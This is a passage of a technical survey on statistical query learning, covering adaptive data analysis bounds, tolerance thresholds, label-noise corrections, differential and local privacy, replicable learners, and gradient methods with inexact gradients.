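For a decade, the best mechanism for answering q adaptive queries to within tolerance τ needed √q/τ² samples, while the strongest lower bound was √q/τ + 1/τ². In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues closed this gap up to logarithmic factors in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, with a mechanism that needs about √q/τ + 1/τ² samples and a proof verified in the proof checker Lean. When q is at most about 1/τ², answering all q queries therefore takes no more samples than answering one, up to logarithmic factors.

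The older analysis requires the plain sample average to stay within τ of the truth for every query, which forces the mechanism to add a lot of noise. Gribelyuk and colleagues drop this requirement. They prove that if the answers are only moderately private, some nearly equal weighting of the examples makes the weighted averages accurate for all q queries. The mechanism has to learn these weights, starting from equal ones. When a check shows that a weighted average is too low, the mechanism shifts weight towards the examples on which φ is large, and when the average is too high, it shifts weight away from them. Each correction lowers a potential function by an amount of order τ². The potential starts at a constant and never becomes negative, so about 1/τ² corrections are enough, however many queries there are.

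The checks need their own data. A single separate sample for all the checks would have to contain about 1/τ³ examples. Gribelyuk and colleagues instead use a chain of about log(1/τ) samples, each used to check the one below it. The number of corrections falls by a factor of four from one level to the next, so less information leaks from the higher samples and they remain reliable.

For a million adaptive queries with τ = 0.01, the costs compare as follows, without constants and logarithms:

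| Method | Samples | q = 1,000,000, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, one shared sample | 1/τ² | 10,000 |
| Fresh sample for every query | q/τ² | 10,000,000,000 |
| Noisy answers, Bassily and colleagues | √q/τ² | 10,000,000 |
| Learned weights, Gribelyuk and colleagues | √q/τ + 1/τ² | 110,000 |

The theorem does not specify the power of the logarithm, so we cannot use it to tell which method is best for, say, a thousand queries. The simple argument may still be better for a learning algorithm that chooses from a small set of possible queries, such as the conjunction learner.

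All of the general mechanisms that do better than drawing a fresh sample for each query use random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that randomness is necessary against an analyst with unlimited computing power, with a proof obtained using ChatGPT. Such an analyst can work out how a deterministic mechanism would answer on every possible sample, then pick queries on which the possible samples lead to different answers, so that each answer rules out a constant fraction of them. After about m log m queries, the analyst knows the sample and can ask a query that fits it perfectly. If the analyst's computing power is limited, a deterministic mechanism can still answer about m² queries, because it can extract a few random bits from the data and stretch them with a pseudorandom generator.

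### Can precise answers replace queries?

Queries and tolerance both affect how much data a learner needs, so a learner might use fewer queries with a smaller tolerance, or more queries with a larger one. The natural measure here is the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number v of inputs that the functions in a concept class can label in every possible way. For conjunctions over n bits, take the n inputs that contain exactly one 0. For any labeling of them, the conjunction of the bits that are 0 in the inputs labeled 0 produces those labels, so v is at least n. There are only 2ⁿ conjunctions, too few to label more than n inputs in every way, so v = n. Parity functions also have VC dimension n.

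A PAC learner needs at least about v/ε examples. Answering q queries with tolerance τ takes at most about q/τ² examples, even with a fresh sample for each query, so q/τ² must also be at least about v/ε. Kearns pointed out that this bound implies little. For v = 100 and ε = 0.1, it allows an algorithm that asks one query with tolerance 0.03, or one that asks 1,000 queries with tolerance 1, even though an oracle with tolerance 1 may answer anything between 0 and 1.

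Kearns bounded the number of queries and their tolerance separately. For every concept class of VC dimension v and every target error ε, there is a distribution under which a learner needs on the order of v/log v queries, each with a tolerance of at most a constant times ε.

The proof picks v inputs that the class can label in every way. One of them always has label 0 and receives almost all the probability. The other v − 1 have random labels and equally share a small multiple of ε. The average of any query with values 0 and 1 then depends almost entirely on the heavy input. If the tolerance exceeds the total probability of the light inputs, the oracle can give the same answer for every target. If the tolerance is smaller, even an exact answer reveals only how many of the v − 1 labels match a pattern that the query specifies. This count is between 0 and v − 1, so it carries at most log₂ v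 bits. With v = 1,000, each answer gives at most 10 bits about the 999 unknown labels, so learning them all takes at least about 100 queries.

The restriction to values 0 and 1 matters here, because a query with value 2⁻ⁱ on the i-th light input when its label is 1 would encode all the labels in a single answer. Recovering them would require a tolerance exponentially small in v, as with the parity query in the previous section. An oracle with tolerance τ can round its answers to about 1/τ different values, so each answer carries about log₂(1/τ) bits, and the learner still needs on the order of v/log(1/τ) queries. Extra precision therefore reduces the number of queries by at most a logarithmic factor, unless the tolerance is too small for any realistic sample to provide.

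A small VC dimension does not guarantee that few queries are enough. Parity functions have the same VC dimension as conjunctions, but learning them with inverse-polynomial tolerance requires exponentially many queries.

### The threshold effect

More queries cannot easily make up for a coarse tolerance. In many problems, a modest number of queries is enough when τ is just below some threshold, but the number needed becomes enormous when τ is slightly above it.

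Suppose x takes 10,000 equally likely values and the label is c(x), where c is unknown and could be any of the 2^10,000 functions with values 1 and −1. The learner only has to find evidence that the labels follow some function and are not coin flips. It queries the correlation of the label with a guess g, which also takes values 1 and −1. If the true correlation is at most τ in absolute value, the oracle may answer 0, as it could for coin flips. To learn anything, the learner must find a guess whose correlation with c exceeds τ in absolute value.

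For a random guess, the correlation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and it is close to normally distributed. The expected number of guesses until one exceeds the tolerance is easy to compute:

| Tolerance τ | 1/τ² | Expected number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 22 |
| 0.03 | 1,111 | 370 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 10²³ |

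Making the tolerance ten times coarser reduces the estimation complexity by a factor of 100 but raises the number of queries by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Choosing the queries more cleverly does not help much, because Hoeffding's inequality implies that at τ = 0.1 a single query detects fewer than one in 10²¹ of the possible functions. The learner therefore needs at least 10²¹ queries to cover them all.

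Feldman's characterization generalizes this argument. Given a set of possible distributions and a reference distribution, such as one with coin-flip labels, it uses the largest fraction of the set that one query can distinguish from the reference with tolerance τ. The number of queries a learner needs is roughly the inverse of that fraction. In many problems, a query's expected value differs from its value under the reference by nearly the same amount for almost every distribution in the set. If the tolerance is slightly above that amount, the query can distinguish almost none of the distributions from the reference.

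The two methods for the planted biclique problem in the previous section show the same pattern, since one needed a tenth of the other's estimation complexity but took more than 10²³ queries instead of 1,024. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015), in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, determined roughly how much estimation complexity is needed for a very common task, estimating the average of random vectors of length at most 1. An estimation complexity of about 1/ε² is enough to get within distance ε of the true average, with only slightly more queries than there are dimensions. No algorithm with polynomially many queries can do this with a substantially lower estimation complexity.

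Theorists therefore often interpret the threshold as the amount of data an efficient algorithm needs, even if a much slower algorithm could succeed with less.

### Reading q/τ² as running time

Many papers combine the number of queries q and the tolerance τ into q/τ² and treat it as a lower bound on running time. The reasoning is that an algorithm needs about 1/τ² examples to answer a query and must evaluate φ on each, so q queries take at least q/τ² steps. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026) explicitly state and use this heuristic in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) instead uses the number of queries alone to represent computing time and the tolerance to represent sample size.

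Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz give some evidence for the heuristic. They study labels that depend on an n-dimensional input only through a few hidden directions. They prove lower bounds on q/τ² for finding these directions and construct algorithms whose running times match the bounds up to a factor of about √n, or a logarithmic factor in some cases.

The amount of data needs its own bound because an algorithm that takes fewer steps can need more examples. In one problem, the label is usually the product of the signs of the input along eight hidden directions, plus some noise. With a small probability, n^(−3/2), it instead comes from a product over four directions, two of which are among the eight. An algorithm that starts with the larger product needs about n⁴ examples and n⁸ steps, while one that starts with the smaller product needs n⁵ examples but only n⁷ steps. The lower bounds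 suggest that no algorithm can achieve both n⁴ examples and n⁷ steps.

However, q/τ² can be far too high as a lower bound on actual running time. Suppose a learner must estimate the correlation of the label with every parity function on 20 bits, each to within about 0.01. That takes q = 2²⁰ queries, or about a million, so q/τ² is about 10¹⁰. But the learner can record the sample in a table with 2²⁰ entries and compute all of these correlations together with the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform. This takes 20 × 2²⁰ additions, or about 21 million, which is about 1/500 of q/τ². The transform uses only averages, so it stays within the statistical query model. It is faster because the queries share most of their arithmetic, which the heuristic does not account for.

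The number of queries can also be far below the running time. The model does not count the computation that decides which query to ask next, and lower-bound proofs usually put no limit on how long φ takes to evaluate. An algorithm may ask few queries and still spend exponential time choosing them.

A bound on q/τ² alone does not determine whether a learner needs many examples or many queries. The condition q/τ² ≥ 10¹² holds for a single query of tolerance 10⁻⁶, which takes a trillion examples and about as many steps. It also holds for 10¹⁰ queries of tolerance 0.1, which one sample of a few thousand examples can answer if the learner fixes the queries in advance.

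## Running statistical query learners on noisy or private data

The sample sizes in the previous section assume correct labels. With random classification noise, the average of a query over a sample converges to the wrong value as the sample grows. Kearns proved that a learner can still answer its own queries from noisy examples by calculating how far the noise shifts each average and reversing the shift.

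### Recovering a clean average

Let φ be a query with values 0 and 1. For any input x, the learner can compare φ(x, 0) with φ(x, 1) without knowing the true label. Let X₁ be the set of inputs on which the two values differ and X₂ the set on which they are equal.

1. On X₂ the label makes no difference to φ, so noise has no effect. The learner estimates b, the probability that x is in X₂ and φ is 1, directly from the noisy sample.
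2. On X₁ a wrong label always turns φ from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Let p₁ be the probability that x is in X₁, and a the probability that x is in X₁ and φ is 1 when the labels are correct. With noisy labels, a becomes a′ = (1 − η)a + η(p₁ − a) = ηp₁ + (1 − 2η)a.
3. The learner can estimate a′ from the noisy sample and p₁ from the inputs alone. Solving for a and adding b gives the clean average:

E[φ(x, c(x))] = b + (a′ − ηp₁)/(1 − 2η).

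For example, let φ be 1 if bit 3 is 1 and the label is 1. Suppose that bit 3 is 1 with probability 0.5, the true average is 0.4 and η = 0.3. Then X₁ contains the inputs whose bit 3 is 1, so p₁ = 0.5 and b = 0. Noise leaves 0.28 of the 0.4 in place and adds 0.03 from the inputs in X₁ whose correct label is 0, so the noisy average is 0.31. The learner recovers the true average by computing (0.31 − 0.15)/0.4 = 0.4, without finding out which labels were wrong.

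Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, gave a shorter proof that also covers queries with real values. It replaces φ with

φ*(x, ℓ) = [(1 − η)φ(x, ℓ) − ηφ(x, 1 − ℓ)] / (1 − 2η).

Averaging φ* over the two possible noisy labels of an input cancels the terms with the wrong label and leaves φ(x, c(x)). In the example, φ* is 1.75 when bit 3 and the label are both 1, −0.75 when bit 3 is 1 and the label is 0, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the noisy data is 0.31 × 1.75 − 0.19 × 0.75 = 0.4.

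### The price in samples

The values of φ* lie in an interval of length 1/(1 − 2η), which is 2.5 in the example. By Hoeffding's inequality, q queries fixed in advance then take

m = ln(2q/δ) / (2τ²(1 − 2η)²)

examples, which is 1/(1 − 2η)² times the number for clean labels. For the conjunction learner with 100 queries, τ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05, the cost grows as follows:

| Noise rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples |
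|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16.6 million |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 25.9 million |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 104 million |
| 0.4 | 25 | 415 million |
| 0.49 | 2,500 | 41 billion |

No method can avoid this factor. Aslam and Decatur cite a theorem of Hans Ulrich Simon that every PAC learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)² under this noise.

Noise also removes most of the reduction in sample size that rare events allow. With clean labels, 58,000 examples were enough for the conjunction learner. Now suppose that η = 0.1 and each bit is 0 half of the time. For a bit in the target, noise alone makes the event "xᵢ is 0 and the label is 1" occur in 5 per cent of the examples. For a bit the learner must drop, the rate is 5.08 per cent. Distinguishing the two rates takes about 3 million examples for 100 bits, by the normal approximation.

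### Guessing the noise rate

The correction requires η, which the learner usually does not know. In the example, the answer would be 0.37 with a guess of 0.25 and 0.45 with a guess of 0.35. Kearns assumes only that the learner knows an upper bound η_b below 1/2. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains how to estimate such a bound from a separate set of examples.

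The learner runs the algorithm once for each guess of the noise rate on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to η_b. It can reuse its estimates of a′, b and p₁, which do not depend on the guess. At least one guess is close enough to the true noise rate to keep every answer within the tolerance, so at least one run produces a good hypothesis. The learner then picks the hypothesis that disagrees least often with fresh noisy examples, since noise preserves the ranking of hypotheses by error.

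The grid has about 1/(τ(1 − 2η_b)²) guesses for η, because the correction becomes very sensitive to η near 1/2. Aslam and Decatur space their guesses closely only near 1/2, so they need about (1/τ)·log(1/(1 − 2η_b)). For η_b = 0.45, this reduces the number of guesses from 100/τ to 2.3/τ, ignoring constants.

The theorem also holds for learners that work only under one particular distribution. Kearns used it to obtain the first efficient noise-tolerant algorithms for several classes, including axis-aligned rectangles in n dimensions. The converse is false, since one specially built class of parity functions is efficiently learnable from noisy labels but not from statistical queries.

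### Bursts, repeated errors and malicious noise

The proof assumes that every label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. Kearns relaxed this by letting the rate change over time. An adversary fixes the sequence of rates before the learner draws any data, and the average rate over the first m examples must be at most η for every m. This covers a machine that usually works but sometimes mislabels a long run of examples. The learner only has to shuffle its sample, which spreads the errors over random examples, almost as if the rate had been constant.

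Under persistent noise, a mislabelled input gets the same wrong label every time it appears. Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001), in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, point out that this makes no difference if the sample is unlikely to contain any input twice, as when inputs are drawn uniformly from an exponentially large set.

Malicious noise is much harsher than random label noise. With probability β, an adversary replaces an entire example, both input and label, with one it chooses. No formula can correct for this, but an adversary who changes 1 per cent of a sample can move the average of a query with values 0 and 1 by at most 0.01. A learner with tolerance τ can therefore handle a noise rate of about τ/2 if it draws enough data to keep the sampling error below τ/2. For the conjunction learner, that rate is only 0.025 per cent.

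Aslam and Decatur proved that every class learnable from statistical queries is learnable with malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε, up to logarithmic factors. They use boosting to run the learner about log(1/ε) times, each time on a reweighted distribution with a target error of 1/4. The queries then need answers accurate to within a fixed fraction of the true probability, and only for probabilities above roughly ε/log(1/ε). An adversary who corrupts much less than an ε/log(1/ε) fraction of the examples cannot push the answers outside this accuracy. The constant of proportionality depends on the class and can shrink as n grows. For conjunctions with k relevant bits, a direct algorithm tolerates a rate of order ε/(k log(1/ε)), regardless of n.

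No learner can tolerate an adversarial noise rate much above ε. Suppose two possible targets disagree on a single input that has probability just over ε. An adversary with β = ε/(1 + ε) can make this input appear equally often with the wrong label and the correct one. The data then look the same for both targets, so any hypothesis is wrong on that input for one of them. For ε = 0.1, a noise rate of 9.1 per cent is enough to cause this. Diochnos calls this kind of proof the method of induced distributions.

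### Noise that depends on the input

Real labellers make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Under Massart noise, each input x has its own noise rate η(x), between 0 and a limit η below 1/2, and Kearns's correction fails. In the example with bit 3, where the true value is 0.4, suppose the noise affects only inputs with correct label 1, at rate 0.3. The noisy average is 0.28, and the formula with η = 0.3 gives 0.325. If the noise instead affects only inputs with correct label 0, at the same rate, the noisy average is 0.43 and the formula gives 0.7.

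Jackson and colleagues noted that a learner that knows the function η(x) can correct the query separately at each input. Otherwise, it would have to guess an entire function instead of one number.

The obstacle is computation, since the data still contain enough information. A hypothesis h disagrees with the noisy labels more often than the target does. The difference is h's error times the average of 1 − 2η(x) over the inputs on which h is wrong, which is at least (1 − 2η) times the error. A learner with unlimited time can therefore still learn by choosing the function with the fewest disagreements. Diochnos shows that it needs no more examples than under random noise, even if an adversary decides which of the eligible labels to flip.

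Efficient algorithms exist mainly for particular classes and distributions. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) compares results for halfspaces. Under random classification noise, polynomial-time algorithms can learn halfspaces for every distribution of inputs. Under Massart noise, the algorithms it lists for general halfspaces assume normally distributed inputs and take quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial.

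Testable learning is a stricter task in which the algorithm cannot assume that the inputs are normally distributed. It has to test the data and either reject them or output a hypothesis that it can certify as nearly optimal. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) proves that a statistical query algorithm for this task needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(1/β²)), where d is the input dimension and β is here a parameter of the noise. The noise rate in its hard example is the same for every input, so the difficulty there does not come from variation in the noise.

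### Differential privacy

The corrections above cope with errors that are already in the data. A learner that tolerates errors in its answers can also add some on purpose. The mechanisms for adaptive queries did this to prevent overfitting, and the same step protects the people whose records the learner uses. Formally, an algorithm M is α-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any output z,

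Pr[M(S) = z] ≤ e^α · Pr[M(S′) = z].

At α = 0.1, replacing one person's record raises the probability of any output by at most 10.5 per cent.

Replacing one of m examples changes the average of a query with values between 0 and 1 by at most 1/m. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number u with density (αm/2)·e^(−αm|u|) to the average. A shift of 1/m changes this density by a factor of at most e^α, as α-differential privacy requires. The added noise has a typical size of 1/(αm), which is much smaller than the sampling error of about 1/√m unless α is tiny.

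For q queries, the learner gives each one a privacy parameter of α/q, and the parameters add up to α. Reyzin states the resulting bound, which he credits to Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith:

m = O( [q/(ατ) + q/τ²] · log(q/δ) ).

The term q/(ατ) covers the added noise and the term q/τ² covers the sampling error. If the learner fixes its queries in advance, using one sample for all of them reduces the sampling term to log(q/δ)/τ².

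The conjunction learner already needs 16.6 million examples for its 100 queries. At α = 1, the added noise has a typical size of 0.000006, and with probability 95 per cent none of the 100 values exceeds 0.00005, a tenth of the tolerance, so privacy requires almost no extra data. At α = 0.1, the noise is ten times larger and uses up nearly the whole tolerance, so the learner needs more data.

### Local privacy

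The Laplace mechanism requires a trusted party that holds all the records. Local privacy has no such party, so each person randomises their own record before sending it. The oldest method comes from surveys on sensitive yes-or-no questions. Each person gives the true answer with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3, which is α-private for α = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This is classification noise with η = 1/3, and the same formula corrects for it. If 40 per cent of people would truthfully answer yes, 46.7 per cent of the reports are yes, and (0.467 − 0.333)/0.333 gives 0.4.

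For a general query, each person computes φ on their own record and adds Laplace noise of size 1/α. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) showed that q queries take about q·log(q/δ)/(α²τ²) people, with a new group for each query. Local privacy requires much more data than using a trusted party. Estimating one probability near 1/2 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 records without privacy. At α = 0.1, it takes about 3,100 with a trusted party and 2 million under local privacy. The conjunction learner would need about 10 billion people at α = 1, more than the world's population.

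Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also proved the converse, so the classes learnable under local privacy are exactly those learnable from statistical queries, up to polynomial factors in the number of queries and samples. Their proof replaces each person's randomised report with a simulated one that has nearly the same distribution.

1. The learner runs R on a fixed dummy record and gets some report w. Let r(w) be the probability of this report for the dummy record.
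2. It uses a statistical query to estimate p(w), the probability that a random person would send w. This is the average of Pr[R(z) = w] over records z drawn from D.
3. It accepts w with probability p(w)/(e^α·r(w)), and otherwise starts again.

Step 1 produces w with probability r(w), so the overall probability of producing and accepting w is proportional to p(w). In the survey example, suppose the dummy record is "no" and 40 per cent of people would truthfully answer yes. Step 1 gives yes with probability 1/3, and the learner accepts it with probability 0.7. Step 1 gives no with probability 2/3, and the learner accepts it with probability 0.4. Yes then makes up 0.233/0.5 = 46.7 per cent of the accepted reports.

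Because R is private, p(w) is within a factor e^α of r(w) for every report w, so a query with moderate tolerance can estimate p(w), and about e^α attempts are enough. Without privacy, a report could be very likely for one person and impossible for the dummy record. The polynomial factors can still be large. Simulating 1,000 reports at α = 1 with a total error of 0.05 requires a tolerance of about 0.000002, which corresponds to more than 10¹¹ samples.

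One consequence is that parity functions are not learnable under local privacy with polynomially many people, although Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found an efficient private learner for them that uses a trusted party. Another is that a learner that asks all its queries at once corresponds to a survey with a single round, while an adaptive learner corresponds to a survey with further rounds of new questions. The two kinds of learner differ on a class called masked parity. Each input has n bits x, an index i and a switch. When the switch is on, the label reveals the i-th bit of a hidden vector, and when it is off, the label is the parity of x defined by that vector, inverted or not according to a hidden bit a.

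Under the uniform distribution, an adaptive learner finds the hidden vector with n queries of tolerance 1/(4n + 1), then finds the bit a with one more query of tolerance 1/5. A non-adaptive learner must choose its query about a before it knows the vector. With polynomially many queries of inverse-polynomial tolerance, it has error at least 1/4 on nearly half of the targets. *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) extended the gap from this artificial class to halfspaces, where a locally private learner limited to a single round needs exponentially many samples if it must succeed under every distribution.

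### Replicable learners

Small differences between samples can also make two runs of the same learner end with different hypotheses. In *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026), a learner is ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples, with the same internal random choices, produce exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. A statistical query learner sees the data only through the answers to its queries, so it is enough to give both runs identical answers. They then make the same queries and reach the same hypothesis.

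Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues showed in 2022 how to use rounding so that two runs of a learner on different samples usually give the same answer. As *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) explains, the learner divides the number line into equal intervals, shifts them all by a random amount that both runs share, and reports the midpoint of the interval containing its sample average. The two runs disagree only if a boundary falls between their averages. With intervals of width 0.01 and averages that differ by 0.0005, this happens 5 per cent of the time. Getting averages that close takes about 1.3 million examples when the probability being estimated is near 1/2, compared with 18,000 for an ordinary answer to within 0.01.

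Answering one query replicably generally takes on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) examples, times a logarithmic factor. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) reduces the expected number to about 1/(τ²ρ) by drawing more data only when the average is close to a boundary. For q queries, the learner can give each one a failure probability of ρ/q, which keeps the total number of examples polynomial. Every efficient statistical query learner therefore has an efficient replicable version. The converse is false, because Noivirt and colleagues found an efficient replicable learner for parity functions, which efficient statistical query learners cannot learn.

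## Gradient methods for convex problems

The learners described so far mostly choose which bits to put in a conjunction. Many practical methods instead adjust a vector of numerical parameters to minimize an average loss. They usually do this by gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Each step needs only averages over the data, which statistical queries can supply.

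### The population gradient

Let w be a vector of n parameters, and let f(w, z) be the loss of these parameters on an example z. The learner wants to minimise the population loss

F(w) = E[f(w, z)], with z drawn from D,

over a set K of allowed parameters. The problem is convex if K contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and if the graph of each loss never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A convex function has no false minima: if no small step within K lowers F, no large one does either.

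For example, suppose the learner predicts a number y from an input x of length at most 1. The prediction is ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and the loss is the absolute error |⟨w, x⟩ − y|. The gradient of a function is the vector of its slopes along each coordinate. Here the gradient with respect to w is x if the prediction is too high and −x if it is too low. (If the prediction is exactly right, the loss has a kink, and the learner can use 0.)

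The population gradient ∇F(w) is the gradient of the population loss. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

∇F(w) = E[∇f(w, z)].

In the example, coordinate i of the population gradient is the average of xᵢ · sign(⟨w, x⟩ − y). This function depends on a single data point (x, y) and has values between −1 and 1, and the learner can specify it because it knows w. The learner can therefore estimate the population gradient with n statistical queries, one per coordinate. Each step changes w, so the next n queries change too.

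### Estimating the mean of a random vector

In their paper on mean vector estimation and convex optimization, Feldman and colleagues treat estimating each gradient as an averaging task, in which the learner must find the mean of random vectors of length at most 1 to within distance ε.

The obvious way to estimate an expected gradient in n dimensions is to make one query per coordinate. If each of the n answers is off by τ, the estimate is off by τ√n, so the learner needs τ = ε/√n for a total error of ε. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, τ is 0.001, which takes about a million samples. An algorithm with direct access to the data needs far fewer. The average of m random vectors of length at most 1 has an expected squared distance from the mean of at most 1/m, so 100 samples typically give an error of 0.1 or less for any n.

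The coordinate queries do badly because they use little of their range. The squares of a vector's coordinates add up to at most 1, so with 10,000 coordinates a typical one is no larger than 0.01, while the query allows for values up to 1. If every coordinate of every vector were at most 0.01, the learner could multiply them all by 100 before asking, and a tolerance of 0.1 would be enough. But some vectors may have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Rotating the axes can spread out such a vector, but the same rotation concentrates another. With n = 4, a rotation that turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½) can also turn (½, ½, ½, ½) into (1, 0, 0, 0).

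Using more directions than dimensions solves the problem. Yurii Lyubarskii and Roman Vershynin, building on a theorem of Boris Kashin, showed that there are 2n directions u₁, …, u₂ₙ such that every vector v of length at most 1 can be written as v = a₁u₁ + … + a₂ₙu₂ₙ, with every coefficient at most b/√(2n) in absolute value. The constant b does not depend on n. With twice as many directions as dimensions, each vector has many representations, and at least one of them, called Kashin's representation, has no large coefficient.

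1. For each direction j, it asks for the average of aⱼ(v)·√(2n)/b with tolerance ε/b. This function has values between −1 and 1.
2. It multiplies the answers by b/√(2n). Each average coefficient is now off by at most ε/√(2n).
3. It adds up the directions, weighted by these coefficients. The directions have the property that a weighted sum of them is never longer than the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The error is therefore at most √(2n · ε²/(2n)) = ε.

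With 2n queries, the estimation complexity is b²/ε², which does not depend on n. The coefficients aⱼ(v) need not be simple functions of v, because φ may be any function the learner can compute on one example.

A simpler method keeps n axes but rotates them at random. Any particular vector is then probably not concentrated on a few axes, though some vectors still are. The learner cuts off every coordinate at a threshold and accepts the small resulting bias. For ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the threshold is about 4.6/√n and the tolerance is 0.011 for every n. The estimation complexity is then about 8,300, compared with a million for plain coordinate queries at n = 10,000. In general, it is larger than 1/ε² by a factor of log(1/ε).

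The lower bound mentioned earlier implies that the number of queries must be exponential in r if the estimation complexity is only 1/(rε²), so little improvement is possible. The estimator of Feldman and colleagues also improves other algorithms that update a vector by an average, such as the Perceptron, a classic method for learning halfspaces.

### Other ways to measure the error

An error in the gradient matters only through its effect on ⟨gradient, w⟩ for w in K, so the right measure of error depends on the shape of K. If K contains the vectors whose absolute values add up to at most 1, only the largest coordinate of the error matters. If K is a cube, the sum of the absolute errors matters. The usual family of measures is the ℓₛ norms, where the ℓₛ norm of v is the s-th root of the sum of |vᵢ|ˢ. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values, ℓ₂ is ordinary length, and ℓ∞ is the largest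 absolute value. The table gives the cost of estimating the mean to within ε when all vectors have norm at most 1, without constants:

| Norm | Estimation complexity | Samples with direct access |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| ℓₛ, 1 < s < 2 | the smaller of n^(2/s − 1)/ε² and (log n/ε)^(s/(s−1)) | the same without log n |
| ℓ₂ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| ℓₛ, 2 < s < ∞ | (log n)²/ε² | 1/ε² |
| ℓ∞ | 1/ε² | log n/ε² |

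For ℓ∞, plain coordinate queries with tolerance ε are enough. The sample count in that row is higher than the estimation complexity because one sample is used to answer all n queries. For norms between ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, the learner splits each vector into about log n pieces and estimates the mean of each piece separately. Within a piece, the nonzero coordinates differ in magnitude by at most a factor of 2, except in the last piece, which collects the smallest ones.

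When an arbitrary symmetric convex body replaces these norms, 2n queries and an estimation complexity of order n/ε² are always enough. Estimating an average of matrices in the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector, is harder than the ℓ₂ case.

### Gradient descent with inexact gradients

Gradient descent may take hundreds of steps, each using a slightly wrong gradient, but the errors do not build up. Let G be the largest possible length of a gradient ∇f(w, z), and suppose that K lies within distance R of the starting point. Let w* be the minimiser, gₜ the estimated gradient at step t, s the step size, and η a bound on the effect of the error, so that |⟨gₜ − ∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w*⟩| ≤ η.

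1. Because F is convex, F(wₜ) − F(w*) ≤ ⟨∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w*⟩ ≤ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η.
2. The learner moves to wₜ − s·gₜ, or to the nearest point of K. Multiplying out the squared distance to w* gives ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ ≤ (|wₜ − w*|² − |wₜ₊₁ − w*|²)/(2s) + sG²/2.
3. Averaged over T steps, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. The average excess loss is therefore at most R²/(2sT) + sG²/2 + η, which equals GR/√T + η for s = R/(G√T).
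4. The learner outputs the average of all the wₜ. By convexity, its loss is no higher than the average of their losses.

The error η enters the final bound only once, however many steps the learner takes. An error at one step moves the next point, but the learner then measures the gradient at that new point.

For G = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the learner can take 400 steps, which makes GR/√T equal to 0.05 and leaves 0.05 for η. Two points of K can be 2R = 2 apart, so each gradient must be accurate to within 0.025. In n = 10,000 dimensions, the 400 steps take 8 million queries with Kashin's representation. The estimation complexity is only 1,600·b², and it would be the same in a million dimensions.

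Mirror descent generalises this argument by replacing squared distance with another measure of distance, chosen to suit K. Feldman and colleagues proved that its error also increases by η. For example, if the absolute values of w's coordinates must sum to at most 1, the learner needs only the n coordinate queries with tolerance 0.025, and the number of steps grows by a factor of log n.

### Smooth and strongly convex losses

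The number of steps falls sharply if F is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. Yurii Nesterov's accelerated method, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones, then has an error of order LR²/T² instead of GR/√T. Alexandre d'Aspremont showed that inexact gradients add at most 3η to this error. With L = 1 and the other numbers as before, the method needs 5 steps and 100,000 queries instead of 400 steps and 8 million queries. The gradients have to be three times as accurate, so the estimation complexity is nine times as high, but it is still of order (GR/ε)².

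Strong convexity reduces the estimation complexity itself. F is strongly convex with parameter κ if, at distance t from any point, it lies at least κt²/2 above its tangent line or plane at that point. An error of length δ in the gradient tilts this plane, changing its height at distance t by at most δt. The curvature term κt²/2 outweighs this change at large t, and at small t the change exceeds it by at most δ²/(2κ), the maximum of δt − κt²/2. To keep this excess below ε, the learner only needs δ of order √(εκ), instead of ε. When ε = 0.001 and κ = G = R = 1, the estimation complexity falls from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constants.

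The table gives the costs for ordinary length, again without constants:

| Population loss F | Method | Queries | Estimation complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further condition | Mirror descent | n(GR/ε)² | (GR/ε)² |
| Smooth | Nesterov's method | n√(LR²/ε) | (GR/ε)² |
| Strongly convex | Dual gradient method | n·G²/(εκ)·log(GR/ε) | G²/(εκ) |
| Smooth and strongly convex | Dual gradient method | n·(L/κ)·log(LR/ε) | G²/(εκ) |

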